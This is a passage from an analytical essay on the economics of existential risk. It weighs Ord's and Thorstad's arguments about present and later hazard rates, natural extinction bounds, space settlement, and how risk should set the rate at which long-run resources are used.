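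Population forecasts over thousands of years deserve little confidence, and the number of digital minds would not depend on human fertility. Thorstad accepts that a digital population designed to value expansion might come far closer to filling the available space. Besides the size of *v*, the demographic objection also affects how preventing extinction compares with preventing lesser catastrophes. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, accept that all future welfare counts equally but question whether population would return to its old path after a catastrophe that left survivors. If a war or famine would permanently lower the number of people, preventing it could have a substantial fraction of the value of preventing extinction.

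Safety work may also have effects beyond this century. Ord's examples, as Sittler reports them, are lessons from nuclear arms control that carry over to other weapons, research on existential risk in general, and stable institutions for dealing with new dangers as they arise. A permanent reduction in risk from *r* to *q*, starting now, is worth

*v*(1/*q* − 1/*r*).

Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth only about 0.56*v*, where *v* is the value of one century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth only *N* times *v*. But permanently lowering risk from 20% to one in a million is worth nearly a million times *v*, because it ends the dangerous period. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that anything people do today could control the risk millions of years from now. Present action would not need to do so if the low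 risk sustained itself, for example because the safe civilisation had spread too widely for any one disaster to reach. If risk was going to fall next century anyway, most of the value of the permanent reduction can't be credited to present action, which leaves the value of getting through this century.

Ord expects later generations to help reduce risk. If doing so is clearly worthwhile, people may eventually recognize this and do much more of it, whatever happens now. This would lower *q* and raise the value of surviving until then. Thorstad sees a coordination problem, because each generation would bear the whole burden of its own restraint but only a tiny fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, and could not punish a careless successor. A single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds about as much risk as a hundred thousand generations that each run a one-in-a-million risk.

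### Uncertainty about later risk

Nobody knows what *q* will be, so a planner should calculate the gain for each possible value of *q* and then average the gains. Because the gain is proportional to 1/*q*, averaging the risks first gives a very different answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% and a 10% chance that it falls to one in a million after this century. The average later risk is 18%, and at that level, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 0.11*v*. But if later risk falls to one in a million, the same cut gains 20,000*v*, and a 10% chance of that makes the expected gain about 2,000*v*.

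A comment on the EA Forum post *The discount rate is not zero* makes the same point about the possibility that we live in a simulation somebody might switch off. A one-in-*n* chance that this danger exists reduces the value of the future at most *n*-fold. A small danger that certainly exists every year, with the same average risk, would reduce that value by many orders of magnitude.

Survival is also evidence about which case is true. In the example, the chance of permanent 20% risk falls from 90% to about half if civilisation survives ten centuries beyond this one, and to about one in 8,000 if it survives fifty. The expected risk for the next century therefore declines over time, although the risk itself does not fall after this century in either case. So a planner should estimate constant risk for the distant future only if they are nearly certain that risk will not fall, which is difficult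 to justify. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad's argument, because a fall in risk can account for nearly all the value of surviving even if the planner thinks it unlikely.

The reply is weaker if the worlds that become safe are already safer this century, because there is less risk in them to remove. If the overall risk this century is still 20%, but is 22% in the worlds that stay dangerous and 2% in the worlds that become safe, the expected gain falls from 2,000*v* to 200*v*. Multiplying the average risk now by the average length of the future would overstate the gain, because it would count long futures that were mostly not in danger as saved by safety work.

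### The limit set by a finite stock

The formula *frv*/*q* grows without bound as *q* approaches zero, but the long-run stock does not. Suppose that it can sustain civilisation at value *v* for *M* centuries, after which nothing more is possible. Surviving this century then secures

*v*[1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*]/*q*

in place of *v*/*q*. When *q* is much larger than 1/*M*, catastrophe will probably come before the resources run out, and the value is close to *v*/*q*, as before. When *q* is much smaller than 1/*M*, the resources will probably run out first, and the value is close to *Mv* however low the risk goes.

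If the future lasts a million years, or ten thousand centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% can be worth at most 200*v*. If it lasts a billion years, the limit is 200,000*v*. In the billion-year case, lowering later risk from one in a million to one in ten million per century raises the value of the cut from about 20,000*v* to about 126,000*v*. Lowering later risk another hundredfold raises that value by a little more than half, and further reductions add almost nothing because the value is already close to the limit.

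Using the stock more slowly would make it last longer but would not increase the total. If *V* is the value of the whole stock, adding *fr* to the chance of survival is worth at most *frV*. This is the gain we weighed against delay in the last section, and a planner can count it in full only when later risk is low enough for the survivors to use nearly all of the stock.

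## Whether existential risk will fall, and how far

All of these results depend on two numbers that nobody can measure: the risk this century, *r*, and the risk per century after the dangerous period, *q*. Estimates of *r* can draw on expert judgements about particular dangers, while estimates of *q* rest mostly on general reasons to expect risk to fall, plus some fairly good evidence about natural risk.

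### Estimates of present risk

Ord's estimate of one in six combines his judgements about separate dangers. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), reports the two largest risks as one in ten for AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Ord puts climate change at one in 1,000 and all natural hazards together at one in 10,000. Without AI, the total would be about 7%. Ord intends the figures to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

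In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is similar, but it also includes permanent tyranny and collapses from which humanity never recovers, so anyone who put extinction alone at 19% should usually have put existential catastrophe higher. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100, but survivors of a collapse might rebuild. MacAskill thinks they very probably would, since farming began independently in several places, industry followed within thousands of years, and a single American coal mine still holds more recoverable coal than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830.

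In a more recent survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of risk per century, but they show that concern on the scale of Ord's is common among people who build the technology.

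None of these numbers comes from a record of similar events. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that the dangers are either extremely rare, entirely new, or the product of several threats acting together, and they think it reasonable to regard Ord's total as partly guesswork. The 2008 survey's agreement with Ord adds little support, since its respondents were attending a conference on catastrophic risk and probably worried about it more than most people. Specialists can also disagree enormously about a single danger. The lowest of the biological estimates in the last section, 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century, is hundreds of times smaller than Ord's one in thirty for engineered pandemics. The lower estimate covers only extinction, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all.

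As the second section showed, the comparison with delay would survive errors of this size.

### The natural background rate

The evidence about natural hazards is much better. Humanity has lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease throughout its history, and could hardly have lasted so long if they were likely to kill everyone in any given year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this long survival to put an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including undiscovered ones.

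"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant rate μ of extinction per year from natural causes, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about one in 500 million if the extinction rate were one in 10,000 per year, about one in a million if it were one in 14,000, and one in ten if it were one in 87,000. The paper therefore treats a rate above one in 14,000 as almost impossible and a rate above one in 87,000 as unlikely. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, has lasted about two million years, which makes a rate above one in 870,000 unlikely.

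One objection is survivorship bias. Scientists can study the record only if their ancestors survived, so perhaps every species that develops science finds a long and misleadingly peaceful past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates were very high, most species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would find a short past. If science arises by chance at a constant rate, the bias changes the limits by a factor of two at most. It becomes serious only if science almost always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

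Other evidence gives similar or lower rates. The highest cited estimate for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and most others are several times lower. Human-like species lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

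The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A disease that would once have died out in a single valley can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, argues more generally that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans lacked. The limits also cover only extinction. Early humans had no advanced civilisation to lose, so we cannot infer from their survival how often nature would permanently destroy one. Even so, Ord's separate estimate of natural existential risk, one in 10,000 per century, is about the same as the limit of one in 8,700 per century from the genus *Homo*.

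### An estimate low enough to reverse the argument

Some people put existential risk far below even the natural limit. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) guesses that human extinction would very rarely be an existential catastrophe. Grilo thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve after a repeat of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and puts the chance that Earth would never fully recover at 0.0513%. If advanced AI caused the extinction, Grilo thinks AI systems would very likely be suitable successors. In a forum comment, Grilo multiplied an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year by a 1% chance that extinction would be existential, giving an existential risk of 10^(−10) a year, but called the figures mainly illustrative.

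At that level, the argument for putting safety before speed fails. The yearly loss from delay is twice the hazard rate, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than two years' worth of risk.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Relative to the natural limit from *Homo* | Relative to the delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey (extinction) | 2.3 × 10^(−3) | 2,000 times | 11 million times |
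| Ord (existential catastrophe) | 1.8 × 10^(−3) | 1,600 times | 9 million times |
| Ord, without AI | 7.7 × 10^(−4) | 670 times | 3.8 million times |
| Near-certain limit on natural extinction | 7.1 × 10^(−5) | 62 times | 360,000 times |
| Limit on natural extinction from *Homo* | 1.1 × 10^(−6) | 1 | 5,700 times |
| Forum estimate (existential catastrophe) | 10^(−10) | 1/11,500 | half |

By Ord's figures, present existential risk is at least three orders of magnitude above the natural rate of extinction and nearly seven above the loss from delay. The forum estimate is about seven orders of magnitude below Ord's.

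Both parts of the low estimate have to be right for the conclusion to change. If extinction were an existential catastrophe half the time instead of 1% of the time, the risk would be 25 times the loss from delay. An extinction risk of one in 100 million a year also allows for very little risk from weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. They suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which makes the risk that year at least one in 3,000. For that risk to be only one in 100 million, fewer than one nuclear war in 33 million would have to cause extinction, and hardly anybody could justify such confidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins do think it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly kill everyone, but scientists still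 disagree about how much soot one would put into the upper atmosphere.

The estimate also omits catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent tyranny, so it is useful mainly for showing how low the risk would have to be before delay mattered more.

### How far risk has to fall

If risk fell to 0.01% per century and stayed there, civilisation would last a million years on average. That level of risk is less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate for this century. Even so, civilisation would have a one in 22,000 chance of reaching ten million years and practically no chance of reaching a billion. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner require the hazard rate to keep falling for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

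For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk would have to average about seven in 100 million per century. That is more than two million times lower than one in six, and about 1,700 times lower than the upper limit on the natural extinction rate estimated from the genus *Homo*. Unless the true natural rate is far below that limit, civilisation would have to protect itself from natural risks as well.

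Protection from asteroids has already begun. MacAskill puts the yearly risk from a collision at about one in 100 million, and notes that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across and over 95% of those above one kilometre. Safely deflecting a dangerous one would be harder. *High risk, low reward* points out that Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because people who could steer one away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

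The low risk also has to last. Suppose a civilisation faces no danger except in one century out of every ten thousand, when its risk is one in six. Its chance of lasting a billion years would be (5/6)^1000, or about 10^(−79). Something therefore has to prevent the danger from returning, or at least make each return rarer or milder than the last.

A long future requires existential risk to fall, but that is no reason to expect it to. People usually attribute high present risk to powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that if this is right, still more powerful technology could make later centuries even more dangerous. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why the danger will stop growing.

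### Settling other worlds

Settlements on other worlds could protect civilisation because some might survive a disaster that destroyed others. If each of nine settlements had a one-in-six chance of dying out in a given century, and the causes were independent, the chance of losing all nine in the same century would be about one in ten million. Survivors could also resettle the worlds where others had died out. The risks from asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are close to independent, because two planets are very unlikely to suffer such a disaster at the same time.

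The calculation fails for any danger that can spread between settlements. If a danger that would reach every settlement has a one in ten chance of occurring each century, total risk per century stays above one in ten however many settlements there are. Thorstad objects that the largest dangers are of this kind. A superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth would have little trouble overcoming a few colonists on Mars, and people able to design a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth could probably carry it to other planets in the solar system. MacAskill agrees about AI and adds permanent totalitarianism, worldwide agreement on a mistaken morality, and doomsday cults.

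By Ord's estimates, space settlement might do little to reduce existential risk at first. If it removed all the risk from nature and climate change, but none from AI or engineered pandemics, this century's risk would fall from 16.7% to about 16.6%. Some writers believe settlement would increase risk by giving rival powers new places and reasons to fight.

Interstellar distances offer better protection. Ćirković argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a disaster that began in another system. But any part of the danger that moved at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the warning. Humanity may also remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, according to MacAskill, who expects economic growth to slow. If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would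 very probably not survive long enough to settle other stars.

Settlement therefore seems a fairly good reason to expect low risk in the very distant future, provided something else brings the risk down first. It is unlikely to end the dangerous period, but it might keep *q* low for millions of years afterwards.

### Dangers that pass

Some technologies may be dangerous mainly while society is adopting them. Economists and philosophers call this transition risk, which society faces once, as it goes through a change. Suppose that ten dangerous technologies remain to be discovered, each with a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives. The total risk is about 18%, and a civilisation that gets through all ten faces no further risk from new discoveries. If there is no limit to the number of such technologies, catastrophe is certain unless the risks shrink fast enough for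 their sum to stay finite.

Discoveries may become rarer. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and society will probably encounter new technologies less often as it does. But this could take thousands of years, and if existential risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 0.4% chance of surviving the next three thousand years.

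Existing dangers would remain even if discovery slowed. Once people know how to build nuclear weapons or engineer a pathogen, the risk continues for as long as somebody can use that knowledge. Only a defence, or lasting control over who has the means to use the knowledge, would remove the risk.

Advanced AI might provide such control. Bostrom has argued that it could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other existential risk. MacAskill describes a related view, in which whoever controls the first superintelligent system could preserve their values indefinitely, settling the future, for better or worse, within a few decades. Either outcome would end the dangerous period quickly. Thorstad mentions the argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. This is a large gap in his otherwise careful case against a fall in risk, since AI accounts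 for about three-fifths of Ord's estimate. But the argument does not establish that risk will fall, because that depends on whether one authority could gain such control, whether it would keep it, and whether its rule would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan and Ord both expect humanity to become safer by becoming wiser. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might hope for prejudice to decline and for people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to learn prudence, patience and self-discipline, and holds that a civilisation can acquire these virtues even if its members do not change much. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that these accounts do not explain why the improvements should come soon, or how they would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude.

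Thorstad then examines two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. Unity would make a government care about everyone's survival instead of only its own citizens'. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven, and by only twenty for a country with 5%. Patience would make governments care more about future generations. Some countries have created commissioners or citizens' assemblies for that purpose, but voters would probably reject a system that gave future generations much more weight than they do themselves.

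The argument about patience seems stronger than the one about unity. Caring twenty times as much about a danger need not reduce it by a factor of twenty. A country might reject a treaty banning some weapon because its own people would lose slightly more than they gained. If it valued the treaty even twice as highly, it might sign, and an effective ban could remove nearly all of that danger. Without agreement, each country has an incentive to leave the work of reducing risk to the others, so international institutions might reduce risk by more than their effect on anyone's concern would suggest. But any such agreement would have to last for an extremely long time or until something more permanent replaced it.

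Rising wealth could also reduce risk, because richer societies can afford to give up more for safety. A later section examines this argument.

### How much evidence so unusual a century needs

Even if each of these reasons has some force, a sharp fall in risk soon after this century would make the people alive now very unusual. MacAskill argues that we should start by giving a very low probability to a claim of this kind, that people today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it.

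MacAskill says that, before considering any evidence, people should reason as if their place in history were random. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if they were among that million than if they were not. The equivalent ratio for a good medical trial whose result is barely statistically significant is about three. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can reach a ratio several million times higher.

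He adds that people are prone to this kind of mistake. Events of one's own time seem important because they are familiar. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Those who want more action on existential risk may also accept high estimates too easily.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. Parfit thought the present important because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and spreads across the stars. If survival is uncertain, the correct prior is the average of 1/*N* over short futures as well as long ones, where *N* is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. This average can be far larger than one divided by the average of *N*. A 10% chance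 that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. A likelihood ratio of less than 10,000 would then be enough to raise the probability to one in ten.

This reply removes most of the supposed improbability by assuming a substantial chance of extinction, so it cannot be used to establish whether present risk is high. It also does not make a long, safe future after this century more likely, because nearly all of the increase in the prior comes from worlds in which humanity dies out early.

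MacAskill also argues that because people today can do more good than an educated European could in 1600, thanks to better science and better moral beliefs, people in the future should be able to do more still. Mogensen replies that the supposed trend is mainly a comparison of the present with everything before it. If random sampling makes the present unlikely to be more influential than all later times, it should also make the present unlikely to be more influential than all earlier times.

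Grilo doubts that we live in a time of perils for a similar reason. The next few decades are a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, so a prior should give them little weight in determining that future's value. On this view, preventing extinction usually leads to a world only slightly better than one that ends soon. Fin Moorhouse replies by comparing humanity to a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island whose only escape is a dangerous week on a raft. One week is a small part of a life, but someone who survives it can expect decades more. This is a good answer to an argument based only on the period's relative length. It applies to humanity only if existential risk will fall and stay low after the dangerous period.

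The present is unusual because humanity still lives on one planet and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. MacAskill accepts that both facts should considerably raise the probability that the present is the most influential time, and regards fast growth as the stronger evidence. He reasons that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there should be at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around the present. Dividing that 10% equally among a hundred centuries gives each a one in a thousand chance, compared with one in ten million for a century picked at random from a billion years.

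The same two probabilities, one in ten million and one in a thousand, can serve as rough estimates of the chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century as soon as this century ends. If it does, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20,000 centuries like the present. A one-in-ten-million chance of such a fall adds only 0.002 of a century to the expected value of the cut. If the chance is one in a thousand, it adds 20 centuries, which is 200 times what the cut would be worth if risk stayed at 20% for ever.

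## How risk sets the rate at which resources should be used

A civilisation that will probably end within a few centuries has little reason to save an exhaustible resource for the distant future, while one that can expect to last a million years should leave nearly all of it to later generations. Economists worked out the best rate of use between these extremes by studying people who don't know how long they will live, and the same mathematics applies to a civilisation. The worked figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the true hazard rates.

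### A stock that does not grow

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), the economist Menahem Yaari multiplied the value of consumption at each future date by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. Suppose a civilisation has a stock *K* of a resource that neither grows nor decays, and uses *c*(*t*) of it in year *t*. Let *u*(*c*) be the value of using *c* in a single year and, as before, let *S*(*t*) be the chance of surviving to year *t*. With no pure time preference, the planner should maximise the sum of *S*(*t*)*u*(*c*(*t*)) over all years without using more than *K* in total.

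Under the best plan, moving a unit of the resource from one year to another brings no gain, so *S*(*t*)*u*′(*c*(*t*)) must be the same in every year, where *S*(*t*) is the probability that civilisation survives to year *t* and *u*′(*c*(*t*)) is the value of one extra unit in that year. If civilisation has an even chance of reaching some future year, an extra unit in that year must be worth twice as much as one today, so the planner leaves less for that year.

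How much less depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about η%. If η is constant, *u*′(*c*) is proportional to *c*^(−η), and the best plan is

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × *S*(*t*)^(1/η).

At a constant hazard rate *h*, yearly use is *c*(0)e^(−*ht*/η), which adds up to *c*(0)η/*h* over all time. This total has to equal *K*, so

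*c*(0) = (*h*/η)*K*.

The remaining stock shrinks at the same rate as yearly use, so each year the planner uses the same share, *h*/η, of what is left.

At a hazard of 0.18% a year and η = 1, the planner uses 0.18% of the remaining stock each year, and half of it is gone after 380 years. With η = 2, the share falls to 0.09% because the planner cares more about keeping consumption even. As η approaches zero, the share grows without limit. At η = 0, value is linear, so every unit is worth the same however much people already have. Spreading use over time then has no advantage, and postponed use might never happen, so the planner should use the stock as fast as possible.

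### Insurance and lasting investments

A person may be able to avoid this trade-off. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Barro and Friedman (1977) show that an uncertain lifetime gives people no reason to consume sooner if they can buy insurance at a fair price, meaning one at which the insurer breaks even on average. Someone with a one-in-six chance of dying within the year could pay $1 now and receive $1.20 next year if they are still alive, and nothing otherwise. The extra 20 cents exactly makes up for the risk of dying before they can collect, so when the interest rate is zero, the best plan is to consume the same amount every year for life.

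Humanity as a whole cannot buy such a contract. Insurers pay surviving customers with money left by those who died, but no one can move resources from a history in which civilisation ended to one in which it survived. The *h*/η rule therefore applies to existential catastrophes, though not necessarily to smaller disasters that countries can insure one another against.

Barro and Friedman also consider education, which they treat as a single investment at the start of life that raises income in every later year. Spending another dollar on it is worthwhile if that adds more to yearly income than one dollar divided by life expectancy in years. Roughly the same test applies to a civilisation with steady consumption that is deciding whether to build something permanent. If it faces a hazard of 0.18% a year for ever, its expected lifetime is about 550 years, so the investment has to return 0.18%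 of its cost each year. If the hazard will fall to one in a million a year after this century, the expected lifetime is about 830,000 years and a yearly return of 0.00012% is enough.

### Resources that earn a return

Factories, forests and money can grow if their owners leave them alone. If the stock earns a return of *g* a year, the best share to use each year becomes

*h*/η + *g*(1 − 1/η).

A higher return favours using less now, because each unit saved turns into more units later, but it also favours using more now, because later generations will be richer. These effects cancel when η = 1, and the planner uses a share *h* of the stock each year whatever the return. With η = 2, a return of 2% and a hazard of 0.18%, the share is 1.09% a year. Removing the hazard would lower it only to 1%, so existential risk may have little effect on the best rate of use for resources that grow. With η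 = 0.5, the formula gives a negative share, and there is no best plan because waiting another year is always better than starting to use the stock.

Under any workable plan, the stock and yearly use both grow at (*g* − *h*)/η. The planner should let the stock grow if its return, *g*, is higher than the hazard rate, *h*, and run it down if its return is lower.

In Dasgupta and Heal's 1974 model of a closed economy, one without trade, the best rate of depleting an exhaustible resource is very sensitive to the discount rate, and so to the hazard rate. Economists' disagreement about discount rates therefore matters a great deal in such an economy. *Resource management in a trading economy* finds, by contrast, that a country that can invest abroad at a fixed return should deplete its resource at a rate that depends on neither the discount rate nor η, at least when the future is certain. It should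 pump oil when the proceeds would grow faster abroad than the oil would gain in value underground. How much of its wealth to consume is a separate decision, and the only one of the two that impatience affects. But humanity as a whole has no foreign assets, so the closed economy is the better model for the world's resources.

### When risk falls after this century

The case η = 1 is the easiest to extend to a changing hazard. When η = 1, the value of an extra unit halves whenever consumption doubles, and the best plan makes yearly use proportional to *S*(*t*), the probability of surviving to year *t*. If civilisation is half as likely to reach one year as another, the plan uses half as much in that year. In the first year, the planner uses the stock divided by the expected number of years civilisation has left.

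The table gives the share of a fixed stock that the planner should use this century if the present hazard is 0.18% a year, or one in six over the century.

| Hazard rate after this century | Expected years left | Share used this century (η = 1) | Share used this century (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% a year (no fall) | 550 | 17% | 8.7% |
| 10^(−4) a year | 8,400 | 1.1% | 0.52% |
| 10^(−6) a year | 830,000 | 0.011% | 0.0052% |
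| 10^(−8) a year | 83 million | 0.00011% | 0.000052% |

If risk does not fall and η = 1, one-sixth of the stock should be used this century, the same fraction as the chance that civilisation ends this century. Each hundredfold fall in later risk lowers that share about a hundredfold, because the stock has to last about a hundred times as long. Doubling η only halves the share, so disagreement about η matters much less than disagreement about later risk, at least for η between one and two, the range economists often use.

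How much to save depends on later risk, and present risk has hardly any effect on it. Suppose that later risk is 10^(−6) a year, η is 1, and some policy cuts this century's risk from one in six to one in a thousand. The share of resources used this century falls from 0.011% to 0.010%, so the planner saves more than 99.98% of the stock in both cases. Present risk does affect how much protection those savings need, because a catastrophe this century would destroy all of them.

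A planner who is unsure about later risk should average the expected number of years left across the possible cases. Suppose, as in the last section, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century, or 10^(−8) a year, as soon as this century ends, and that it will otherwise stay at one in six per century. The expected number of years left is then about 84,000, nearly all of it from the unlikely safe case, and the planner should use only 0.11% of the stock this century. If the chance of safety is instead one in ten million, the share is 16%, almost as high as if risk would never fall. With η = 1, these shares are the same whether or not people will learn next century which case is true.

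These plans assume that even a very small amount of the resource has some use. At a later risk of 10^(−8) a year, the planner uses only one part in 83 million of the stock in the first year. If society needs a minimum amount of a mineral every year to feed itself, it can't spread the supply that thinly, and will have to recycle the mineral or find a substitute before the supply runs out. The plans make more sense for the long-run stock as a whole, which is so large that a very small share could support an enormous civilisation.

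### Present wealth as a share of the long-run stock

People today use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, or one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output of about 4 × 10^26 watts. The Sun is itself a tiny part of the long-run stock of resources. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a civilisation travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach stars and stellar remnants with a total mass of about 10^20 Suns. Power use is only a rough proxy for wealth, but the error can hardly matter when the numbers are this far apart.

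Let *s* be present wealth as a share of the long-run stock, and suppose that a planner could either enjoy all of it now or spend all of it on safety. If value is linear and *p* is the probability of surviving to use the rest, enjoying the wealth now gives an expected *s* + *p*(1 − *s*) of the stock's value. If spending it on safety would raise the probability of survival to *p* + *d*, that gives (*p* + *d*)(1 − *s*). Safety is better when

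*d* > *s*/(1 − *s*),

which is very nearly *s*. Even if the long-run stock contained only the Sun, a gain in survival of one in 20 trillion would be enough. Reducing this century's one-in-six risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by 1.7 percentage points, about 300 billion times as much.

This does not mean that humanity should spend everything it has on safety, because it also needs its present wealth to reach the rest of the stock. If rebuilding that wealth took a thousand years, humanity would lose about 2 × 10^(−7) of the reachable galaxies to the delay, or four million times *s*. The danger during those years would matter far more, since at a hazard of 0.18% a year civilisation would probably not survive them. The small size of *s* shows how little present consumption matters compared with survival if value is linear, an assumption that many people reject.

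Grilo would reject any such comparison because he thinks preventing extinction usually makes the future only slightly better. For illustration, he assumes that the increase in the probability of each possible future shrinks exponentially with the number of lives it contains, so the gain from futures with 10^52 lives is practically zero.

That calculation depends heavily on the unit. Because Grilo counts in single lives, the increase is almost zero for futures with a few hundred lives or more. He estimates that one more year of human history amounts to 80 million lives, so the formula implies that preventing extinction would almost never give humanity even one more year.

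The underlying objection is still a good one, and it concerns later risk. Grilo favours a model that assumes existential risk work has no effect after the year 3023. If the hazard falls to 10^(−6) a year after this century, more than 99.9% of the civilisations that survive the century will still exist in 3023, and it is hard to see why the effect of saving them should stop then. Few will still exist if the hazard stays high. If only a fraction *k* of those who survive this century go on to use the long-run stock, the gain in survival has to exceed about *s*/*k* instead of *s*. If risk stays at 20% per century for another fifty centuries before it falls, *k* is about 0.000014 and the threshold rises to about one in 290 million, which is still a very small gain. For the 1.7-percentage-point gain to fall short, *k* would have to be below about one in 330 billion. Even at a risk of one in six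 per century, it would take about 146 more centuries for *k* to fall that low.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe a way of saving that would leave almost all resources unused for more than a trillion years. They suggest it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe old enough to have produced many civilisations. Older civilisations may have gathered what they needed and may now be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season) until the universe is colder.

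The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means that each calculation could be run backwards. But they still make errors, and correcting errors requires erasure. If a civilisation sheds its heat into the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, each erasure will require less energy as the universe expands and the background cools. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature settles at about 3 × 10^(−30) degrees. A joule of energy could then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as today, and the energy in the Earth's mass alone could power more computing than the whole observable universe could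 do now.

A civilisation would struggle to get the full gain, because its own activity would keep it warmer than the background. One the size of a galactic supercluster would stay at about 3 × 10^(−11) kelvin even if it used only one watt. Sandberg and colleagues regard 10^(−8) kelvin as more realistic, since cooling below that temperature no longer reduces memory errors. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when each joule will allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

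Existential risk determines whether such a wait could be worthwhile. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to continuous growth of about 5 × 10^(−11) a year. If value is linear in the amount of computing, waiting is worthwhile only if the hazard rate during the wait is below this growth rate, which is about one in 200 million per century. A hazard rate of 0.18% a year is nearly 40 million times too high. Even the second planner from the first section, who faces a risk of one in ten million per century, should not wait, because the chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years would be about 10^(−608), far too small for the gain to make up for.

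Sandberg and colleagues accept that aestivation makes sense only after a civilisation has dealt with its urgent threats, and that a species still in danger from its own actions has good reason to discount the far future. They propose protecting the sleeping civilisation with automatic systems and spare copies. If the number of copies keeps rising slowly, the system has some chance of lasting for ever, because cumulative risk can then stay finite. The civilisation would also need to keep younger ones from taking its resources. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a civilisation devoted to computing could keep most of its activity in efficient local sites while sending cheap probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars, which would give the resources it is saving some of the protection they need.

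Sandberg and colleagues add that the huge gain from waiting strengthens Bostrom's argument for reducing risk early. It strengthens the case for safety over present consumption, because present wealth becomes an even smaller share of what civilisation could achieve. But it does not increase the break-even delay by a factor of 10^30, because the value of the whole stock cancels out of that calculation.

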